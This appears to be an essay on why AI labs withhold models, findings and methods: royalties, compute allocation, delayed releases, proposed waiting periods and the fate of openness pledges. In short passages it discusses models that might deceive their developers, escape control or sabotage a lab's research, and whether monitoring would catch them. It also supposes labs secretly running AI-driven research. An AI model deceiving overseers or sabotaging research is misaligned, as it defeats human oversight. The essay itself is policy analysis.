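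A share in discoveries could be more profitable per dollar of sales, because a royalty costs almost nothing to collect. But a 5% royalty on a drug that sells $1 billion a year brings in $50 million, and OpenAI would need 6,600 such drugs to reach $330 billion. Partners may also decide they don't need the lab. The robot maker Figure stopped working with OpenAI and built its own models because it wanted AI designed for its robots.

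### When a lab would delay publishing a finding

Royalties are too small to support the valuations, but they could still change what a lab does with an individual finding. Suppose a drug company pays a lab $200,000 in usage fees and finds a promising compound with the lab's model. If the lab earns only fees, it loses nothing when the drug company publishes the compound's structure, and the publicity may attract more customers. Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system is good advertising to biologists.

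If the lab instead has a 5% royalty on a drug that might sell $1 billion a year, it could lose $50 million a year by letting competitors copy the compound. Owning shares in the drug company gives the lab a similar interest in secrecy. Few new compounds reach patients, so the expected loss is much smaller than $50 million, but it could easily exceed the fees.

Patent rules are mainly a reason to delay publication until a patent application has been filed. In Europe, an inventor who publishes first generally loses the right to a patent. The United States allows inventors to file up to a year after publishing, but a company that wants patents in both places has to file before it publishes.

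Filing does not remove every reason for delay. Competitors who see the structure can test related compounds, like the rival in Arrow's example of the heat-resistant metal, so the partners may want time to test and patent the best alternatives themselves. A patent also lasts 20 years from filing, and clinical trials use up years of that time, so filing early leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. But patent offices generally favour whoever files first, and a lab whose competitors have similar models cannot safely wait long.

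Other findings do not fit this pattern. Nobody can patent a mathematical proof, and a lab that sells access has a strong reason to publish one quickly, before a competitor's model finds it too. A better training method benefits the lab mainly while rivals lack it, so the lab would probably keep it secret with or without a royalty.

Findings that a model makes largely on its own are harder to patent. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. If no person contributed enough to a discovery to count as its inventor, the lab and its partner may be unable to patent it, and would then have a reason to keep it secret for as long as they could. With a drug, the secrecy would end soon after sales began, because any competent chemist can buy a pill and analyse it.

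## Keeping the strongest models for internal use

Every answer a lab sells takes computing power that the lab could have used for its own work or for research towards the next model. As models get better at AI research, a lab's strongest model may become worth more inside the company than customers would pay for it. Economists would ask where an additional chip earns the most, which can be answered without considering secrecy.

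### Dividing up the chips

A lab gets the most from its chips when the last unit of computing power earns the same in every use. If one more unit would bring in $3 million from customers and $5 million through research, the lab should move chips to research. As it does, the gap narrows, because the lab runs its most promising experiments first and drops its lowest-paying customers first.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power. It gives s units to customers, b to a business of its own and r to building the next model. In millions of dollars a day, these are worth

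12√s, 5√b and 6.5√r

The research figure is how much the lab expects a day's experiments to add to its later income, mainly by making the next model arrive sooner. The table shows the best way to divide the chips with these returns and with a model that makes research two or four times as valuable.

| Value of research | Customers | Own business | Next model | Income from customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
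| As above | 68 units | 12 units | 20 units | $99 million a day |
| Twice as high | 43 units | 7 units | 50 units | $78 million a day |
| Four times as high | 17 units | 3 units | 80 units | $50 million a day |

From the first row to the last, the lab cuts customers' computing power by three-quarters but loses only half its income from them, because it cuts the least valuable work first. A lab could therefore move most of its chips to research and still have a large business.

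This happens only if research improves faster than the other uses. If the model that makes research four times as valuable is also worth twice as much to customers and in the lab's own business, research gets 50 units instead of 80.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much a dollar of compute is worth when it is used for internal research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher who guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. By comparison, Anthropic's customers paid about $2 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If the guess is anywhere near right, labs have a strong incentive to use compute for their own research.

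But customers always get something in this example. Somebody will always pay a great deal for the first unit, so a shortage of chips leads to high prices and small volumes. A lab that refuses to sell its best model at any price must have some reason other than a chip shortage.

### How long labs have held models back

| Model | In use inside the lab | Outside access | Time held back |
|---|---|---|---|
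| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | By 19 July 2025, when OpenAI announced its result | None by 28 August 2025 | At least 40 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | Partners on 7 April; a public model of the same class on 9 June | 42 days for partners, 105 for the public |
| The strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Unknown | None by 24 November 2026 | Unknown |

The olympiad model was still months from release when AI Frontiers described it in late August 2025, so the 40-day gap is a minimum. The same article mentions a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data. Only Google staff can use it, and Google has no plan to release it, since the tool is for its own engineers.

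Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version of Mythos Preview for misbehaviour before opening it to staff, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Further tests showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write attacks that used them. Anthropic decided against a general release and offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

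Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass risky requests, such as some about hacking or biology, to a weaker model. The public therefore waited 15 weeks for most of the capabilities of a Mythos-class model and still doesn't have the rest. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version of Mythos is available only to vetted security specialists and life scientists.

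The main source on the latest models is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. Some employees doubted that the companies could ever release them safely, and people at both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal.

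The sources are anonymous and don't quantify the gap. But part of their account has public support, because a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Anthropic published the finding but kept the model internal.

### Whether the gap will grow

Measured in months, the gap has not clearly grown. It was 15 weeks for Mythos, compared with seven months for GPT-4 and ten months for the work behind o1, though the three periods start at different stages of development.

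The gap may well have grown in terms of capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did up to late 2025. At that rate, a 15-week gap represents as much undisclosed progress as a 30-week gap did before.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the delay before release to get longer. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that preparing a model for release takes a lot of work that does nothing for the lab's research, such as building filters against misuse, setting up secure hosting with cloud companies, and training the model to make slides and animated videos. A lab that thinks it is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, also expects to earn much more by getting there first than by selling a little more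 of its current model. Patel also thinks releases may become unpopular if each one threatens the jobs of another group of workers.

A lab might go further and hide an entire "intelligence explosion", the term researchers use for a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. Secrets would be easier to keep with AI workers than with human researchers, who gossip and change jobs, because AI workers stay in the data centre, where the lab can read everything they write and erase their memories. A few people could direct thousands of AI workers without most of their colleagues knowing what was happening, and an employee who spoke up might sound like another person exaggerating what AI can do. The lab could cover its costs in the meantime by selling weaker models.

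Competitors limit how long a lab can keep its strongest model for internal use, because customers soon switch to newer models, as the OpenRouter sales showed. A lab with a two-month lead can keep two months of progress to itself and still sell the best model on the market. If it holds back more than that, customers start to leave. This limit weakens if every leading lab holds back, because older models then stay competitive for longer.

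Labs also need customers' money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion it has promised to spend on computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic is bound by its commitments while its customers can leave at any time. Investors could make up the shortfall for a lab that had little to sell, but they would want evidence of progress, which is hard to show to enough investors without it reaching rivals.

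Total secrecy looks the least likely outcome. Data centres are visible from space, and foreign intelligence agencies have strong reasons to watch them. More than two dozen people leaked the information in Mills's article. Rivals learned from it that stronger models exist, but they did not gain access to them or learn how they were made.

Finally, a lab that keeps its model for internal use loses what outsiders would do with it. Few AI researchers know much about steelmaking or tax law. People who do can find uses the lab would not think of, and they will pay for access to the model.

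### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to take part and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Seventeen of the 25 respondents expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Field and colleagues also asked whether labs would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government.

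| Reason to keep a model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, and fear of the abilities spreading | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Value of outside customers' expertise | 4 |
| | | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

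Only 14% of the people invited took part, and some joined because earlier participants or contacts recommended them, so the proportions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The reasons participants gave are more useful. One start-up founder thought people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because labs have to show revenue growth to raise another $20 billion every year. Another participant described a compromise in which a lab keeps its largest model to itself and distils it into cheaper ones to sell.

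Events since then partly favour the minority. Scientific American reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. The model clearly speeds up the lab's work, yet Anthropic also sells it to programmers outside the company. The majority may still be right about models that can do the research by themselves.

### Four reasons to hold a model back

A lab may restrict a model to protect its earnings, prevent harm, save computing power or avoid a reaction from the public or the government. These motives often lead to the same decision, so the details of a restriction are better evidence of the lab's motive than the restriction itself.

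A lab that wants to protect its informational rent cares mostly about who uses the model. It would turn away competitors and block AI research, but sell to a hospital. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, which owns a rival lab, and not to hospitals in general, so rent does not explain its choice of partners well. However, the terms did limit Google to cybersecurity work. Fable 5 also diverts some requests that look like distillation attempts, which protects Anthropic's lead.

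If a lab withholds a model to prevent misuse, it should release the model once its safeguards can block dangerous requests. Mythos fits this pattern closely. Anthropic said in April that wider access would depend on better safeguards, and released Fable 5 with them two months later. Anthropic chose to restrict access even though, according to the system card, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, did not require it.

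Some labs may instead fear that the model itself will deceive people or escape their control. Such a lab should also restrict its own staff's use of the model, since they give it access to the company's systems. An Anthropic spokesperson accepted this, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If those requirements also slow internal use, that would be good evidence of a safety motive. Rent becomes a more plausible explanation if they delay only the public release, because OpenAI would keep the research benefit.

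A shortage of computing power should show up as high prices, waiting lists and delays that end when new chips arrive. Mythos Preview was expensive, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Miraflow quotes Anthropic calling it "very expensive to serve". But a lab that was only short of chips would let customers use the model for anything they were willing to pay for. Anthropic also promised $100 million in free use, enough for up to 800 billion output tokens, but this is less than a day of the company's revenue, so it doesn't rule out a shortage.

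A lab that feared a public or government reaction would have reason to hide its model's capabilities as well as the model itself, or to time its releases around elections and new laws. Anthropic did the opposite in April, when it published a long account of what Mythos Preview could do, but it may be more cautious next time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Anthropic had to make Mythos 5 unavailable, and later restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval.

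For Mythos Preview, the risk of misuse is the best explanation, though the cost of running the model may have played a part. There is too little evidence on the models Mills describes to tell the motives apart. The labs' own accounts can't settle the question either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

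### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called on labs to slow down. The second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a rule for legislators to adopt. After training a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

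The lab could still sell the model during those two or three months. The rule would make selling more attractive, because the model could not yet do the research that might otherwise have been its most valuable use.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may extend it. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have expected the promises to cost much.

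The main objection is that the wait is too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He estimates that it would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

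The delays are short because the lab goes on working with its previous model. If a new model makes research g times as fast, then a wait of w days costs the lab

w(1 − 1/g)

days of progress. With a 60-day wait and a model that speeds up research by half, the lab does 60 days of work that would have taken 40, so it loses 20 days. Six such models in a row would cost it 120 days. If each new model made research ten times as fast, the loss would be 54 days per model. The rule therefore costs little while progress is gradual and much more if it suddenly speeds up, which is the situation Amodei is most worried about.

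These forecasts all come from one model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. But they would have to be wrong by a large factor for a 60-day wait to add the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days and compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

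A waiting period would also be hard to enforce. Training produces a long series of versions, called checkpoints, and a lab could begin the waiting period with an early one, then use a much better one when it ends. Outsiders also can't see what a lab does with a model in its own data centre. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that labs file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor and use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait is over. The auditor could make exceptions in an emergency, such as when a lab needed a new model to stop an older one that was causing harm. This proposal would block all ordinary internal use during the wait, whereas Amodei's rule covers only research on better models.

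A lab that waits alone may also fall behind rivals that don't. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small exception.

### Requiring a public release first

Patel likes the waiting period but would add the condition that no lab could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Labs could take as long as they needed to make the model safe, and they could block the public version from helping with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for that while American labs waited.

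Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February. A 14-day wait from that date would have ended on 10 March, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days would have ended between 25 April and 25 May. If Fable 5 counts as the public release, Patel's rule would have kept Mythos Preview out of research until 7 September.

Patel argues that this would let the public and governments see what labs can do, reveal faults while there was still time to fix them, and stop one company from getting far ahead. It would also directly reduce the rent, because a lab could no longer use a model to extend its lead while keeping it from rivals and customers.

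The obvious objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel answers that a lab that can't trust its safeguards enough to release a model has even less reason to trust that model to build its successor, since a hidden fault could pass into every later model. This answer is more convincing when the danger is that the model will deceive its developers than when the danger is misuse. A model that would help a stranger make a biological weapon may be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers, and keeping it from them wouldn't reduce the risk from the stranger. Patel replies that monitoring too weak to catch the stranger would also miss a model sabotaging the lab's research. That is a reason to improve the monitoring, but detecting misuse and detecting sabotage are different enough that a lab could be good at one and bad at the other.

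Public release would also give rivals 90 days to collect the model's answers for distillation. Refusing questions about AI research would not prevent this, because a rival can learn a great deal from ordinary programming answers. And since the 90 days would start only at release, a lab in a hurry would have a reason to rush its safeguards.

Legislators would have to define a public release carefully. A lab could price its best model so high that almost nobody would buy it, serve a handful of customers, and start its research 90 days later, when outsiders would still know very little about the model.

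## Openness pledges and what became of them

Several AI labs voluntarily promised openness, usually while they were new or behind, and some later narrowed the promise. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a general problem with such promises, called time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but stops being the best one to carry out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government promises patents to encourage inventors, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it.

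### A promise that becomes expensive to keep

Suppose a new lab wants to hire researchers who care about open science. They will work for $30 million less in total if they believe the lab will keep publishing even after it takes the lead. Publishing costs the lab almost nothing while it is behind, because rivals have little to learn from it. If it takes the lead, publishing will cost $200 million in profits lost to imitators. The founders think they have a 10% chance of taking the lead, so the expected cost of the promise is $20 million.

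| Kind of promise | Saved on pay | Expected cost later | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Not binding, but researchers believe it | $30 million | none | $30 million |
| Not binding, and researchers doubt it | none | none | none |

A lab would gain $10 million by binding itself to its openness pledge if researchers distrust it, but it does better not to bind itself if they already take its word. The founders may be sincere when they make the pledge, since success is unlikely and the expected cost is only $20 million. If they do succeed, the lab has already saved on pay, and keeping the pledge will cost it a certain $200 million.

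The lab might still keep its pledge for the sake of its reputation, but only if breaking the pledge would cost it more than $200 million, for example because researchers leave or customers doubt its other promises.

### OpenAI from its founding to GPT-4

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it would share any patents with the world and that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". This wording did not oblige them to publish. The founders also wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the statement in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*. OpenAI's own page now reads only "as possible".

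*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows how much the founders thought about hiring. Three days before the launch, Elon Musk told Sam Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 a year plus a small stake in start-ups, while one member had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's research lab. The mission was evidently worth a lot of money to the team, though the emails don't show how much of the appeal was openness rather than the nonprofit structure or good colleagues.

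On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, answered a critic's warning that open-source AI could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to show that Musk had accepted the plan, but the main text of its post ends the quotation just before the words about recruitment. VentureBeat printed those words from the emails OpenAI released with the post.

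This makes OpenAI an imperfect example of time inconsistency. At least some founders already expected it to become less open when they were using openness to recruit, and the public did not know this. OpenAI's position was closer to the second row of the table.

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. By then it also had a financial reason to publish less, having realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and received an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling published by FindLaw, sets out these terms and quotes Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin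 Scott, who doubted in 2018 that OpenAI's donors had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

OpenAI then disclosed less with each main model until competition from open models brought it partway back.

| Model | Weights | Method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Published in stages over nine months | Mostly published |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Private; access for a fee | Size and main data sources published |
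| GPT-4 (2023) | Private; access for a fee | Almost nothing published |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Published under an open licence | Partly published |

The GPT-4 technical report omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. In January 2025, after DeepSeek had published a strong reasoning model, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. The company released gpt-oss that August but kept its best models closed.

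### What the courts have decided

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and sued it in 2024. He accused the company of breaking a commitment to open-source its language models, and OpenAI answered that no formal founding agreement existed (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use them for a particular purpose, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

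The judge's January 2026 ruling dealt more directly with openness. OpenAI's founders had agreed that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". Its certificate of incorporation adds the words "when applicable", which leave OpenAI much discretion over when to do so. Musk said he had donated on condition that OpenAI stay open source and nonprofit. She found enough evidence on each side to send that dispute to trial.

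No court has yet decided whether OpenAI made a binding promise of openness or whether it broke one. After three weeks of testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

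### Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese labs

Meta never relied on selling access to its models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave this as a reason why publishing the weights of Llama, its main model family at the time, would not undercut its revenue. A year later, while Meta was assembling a superintelligence team, he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

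Meta's policy on open weights has been mixed in 2026. On 10 August it released an open-weight model and promised more, while Zuckerberg asked for lower US barriers to open models (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). Three weeks later, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

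On 15 October, Meta published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). An image file on that page has "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights" in its name, which suggests that Meta opened version 1.2 after it had already moved on to 1.3. If so, Meta gave up fairly little by releasing the weights, because models lose market share within months anyway.

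In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made researchers persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher told the newspaper that the lab would not release the transformer paper today. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, but not those of Gemini, its main product.

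Chinese companies now supply most of the widely used open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that on 1 September the four highest-ranked models were closed and the next four open. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. They don't open everything, however. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed.

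Open weights also leave much of the method private. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data details that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### What companies disclose

The most systematic record of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, with some help from AI agents, and checked all of it by hand.

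The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Four frontier labs appear in all three editions.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |

The fall in the average exaggerates the change. Four companies were new to the index and scored poorly. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half the drop. The researchers also rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter, but these changes can't explain why Meta lost 29 points and Google only six under the same rules. The two labs that led this group in 2023 had both made openness part of their public identity, and they now rank last in the group.

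Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models. The economic argument for secrecy would predict the first two, since they are parts of the method. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had an average score of only 30 despite releasing open weights.

Wan and colleagues instead think the scores mainly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, because no common pressure pushes all of them the same way. IBM's score is good evidence that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but no frontier lab scored above 46. IBM's models are not at the frontier, so rivals have less to gain from copying them, and it sells mainly to other companies, which may value the information it discloses.

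### How giving a model away can pay

A company can profit from a free model if it sells something people use with it. Suppose a customer will pay $100 a month in total for a model and the rented chips to run it. If the model costs $40, the owner of the chips can charge at most $60, but if the model is free, the limit rises to $100. Alibaba, which rents out computing power, may gain this way. Meta can use better models to make its social networks more attractive. The gain is small if many companies sell the same accompanying product, because competition then forces them to pass most of it on to customers.

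A follower can also weaken a leader by publishing its model. Suppose a leading lab earns $90 million a month from its model and a follower earns $10 million. If the follower publishes a model of similar quality and prices fall to the cost of the chips, the follower gives up $10 million a month, while the leader loses $90 million a month that it could have spent on its next model. A follower therefore has much less to lose from openness than a leader.

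Free models also attract developers, who write software around them. Their habits can turn a model's formats into a standard, which makes it easier for the company to sell them later products. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from data on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, future benefits cover the rest, because the owner learns from what developers do with one model and uses it to improve the next.

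Jamison and Yu assume that companies choose the degree of openness that pays them best, so their estimate counts any openness that short-run revenue can't explain as an investment in the future. A company that published its models out of pride, or to please a government, would look the same in the data. They also cite Habibi (2025), who found that the incentive to open a model may decline as its quality approaches the frontier, the same change as in the two-period example.

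### DeepSeek, the open lab of a trading firm

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, along with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. If advanced AI made money mainly through secret trading, a hedge fund would be the least likely owner to give its models away. High-Flyer, like other hedge funds, keeps its trading strategies secret, so Liang has released a general tool while protecting forecasts that lose their value when others have them.

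The complement argument fits DeepSeek poorly, because it had little else to sell. Trading profits paid for its early research, so it could do without revenue from models for a while. Recruitment better explains its openness. In a 2024 interview, Liang argued that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. He thought openness helped attract talent, much as OpenAI's founders had thought in 2015.

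R1 also hurt the leaders. A week after its release, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17% in a day, and Altman made his remark about the wrong side of history later that week. A fund that had shorted Nvidia beforehand would have profited from openness in the way Hirshleifer described. But High-Flyer trades mainly in Chinese shares, and there is no public evidence that it made such a bet.

DeepSeek's incentives may now be changing. By Mozilla's count, it overtook Google on 3 August 2026 as the company with the most requests on OpenRouter. On 16 August it raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase that Mozilla recorded for an open model. The published weights limit how much DeepSeek can charge, because another company can run the same model for a lower price. To earn much more from its lead, DeepSeek would have to hold back the weights of a later model.

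### Mathematics as a test

In mathematics, a lab can easily publish a finding without the method behind it. OpenAI published the proofs that its models found in 2026, but not the full method that produced them. A lab gets credit for a proof only if others can check it, and publishing the proof doesn't teach rivals how to train a model. A method that improves mathematical reasoning probably also helps with programming, which customers pay for, so the lab has a commercial reason to keep the method secret.

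If labs publish when it helps their reputation and withhold when imitation would cost them money, followers should be more willing than leaders to publish their methods. DeepSeek was more open than OpenAI and Google about its work on olympiad mathematics. OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal results in the mathematics olympiad in July 2025 but did not release the models' weights. In November, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which performed at a similar level, with a paper on how it had trained the model.

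Leading labs can also be expected to become more open about a method once they have something better. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had helped reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It published the full method in *Nature* almost 16 months later, when a newer Google model had already reached gold. These few cases all fit the pattern, although slow academic publishing may explain part of the delay.

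### Whether labs closed for safety

Labs may also have become less open because open release became more dangerous. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone with the right skills can train the safeguards out. This matters more as models become able to find software flaws or help with weapons. OpenAI's founders had this concern before they had any models. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The Charter's warning in 2018 was also based on safety and security concerns.

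Safety is a good reason to keep the weights of the strongest 2026 models private, and it would probably be enough without any commercial motive. It is a less convincing reason for GPT-4. Sutskever told The Verge in March 2023 that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. The 2019 Microsoft licence barred open release for a year whether or not the model was dangerous.

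A lab's treatment of its older models can also help show whether it withholds weights for safety or for commercial advantage. A lab concerned only with safety should publish an old model's weights once equally capable models are freely available. By July 2023, Meta had published the weights of Llama 2, which was more capable than the original GPT-3. Keeping GPT-3's weights private could no longer prevent much harm, yet OpenAI did not respond by publishing them. It may have had other reasons, such as the risk of lawsuits over training data.

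A lab that keeps its mathematics research secret may be trying to prevent misuse or to protect its commercial lead, since a better way to train reasoning could help hackers as well as competitors. A more useful test of its motive would be whether it reveals how much computing power a proof took and how many attempts failed. Those figures would be of little use to anyone planning an attack, but rivals and investors could use them to judge the lab's progress.

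### What makes a pledge binding

In the two-period example, a promise binds only if breaking it costs the lab more than the $200 million it would save, but most openness pledges carried no penalty.

Charter terms can penalise a company for abandoning openness if somebody has the right and the motive to enforce them. The January 2026 ruling helps because the court accepted that a donor can sue to enforce the purpose of a gift, instead of leaving this to the state's attorney general. But the terms have to be precise, because a court could hardly penalise a company for failing to "seek to" do something "when applicable". Donors also have to sue within the time limit, and it is hard to know when that period began if a company became secretive gradually.

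An open licence is much firmer than a pledge. The Apache licence that OpenAI used for gpt-oss is expressly perpetual and irrevocable for anyone who complies with its terms, and copies of the weights are already on other people's computers. But the licence covers only what OpenAI has released, so the company could stop publishing weights without breaking it.

A lab could commit to publishing the weights of each future model by a fixed date, such as 18 months after launch. Outsiders could then see at once whether it had kept its word. Mozilla's ranking already has a separate label for models whose weights a company has promised but not released. The delay would let the lab earn most of a model's potential revenue, though publishing the weights would still reveal knowledge that rivals could use.

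A stronger pledge takes the decision away from the company. The maker of Qt, a toolkit for building software, has an agreement with a foundation linked to KDE, a group of open-source developers. If the company stops releasing a free version, the foundation may publish Qt under a very permissive licence. An AI lab could similarly deposit its model weights with a trustee required to release them on an agreed date.

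A pledge firm enough to keep a lab open when secrecy is more profitable might also force it to publish something dangerous. An exception for safety solves this, but a lab that judges its own exceptions can use them whenever openness would reduce its profits. Altman's 2015 proposal had that weakness, because the board giving consent would have been OpenAI's own. An outside body would have to decide, and it would need to see the lab's evidence of danger.

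## Promises to share the gains when only the lab knows their size

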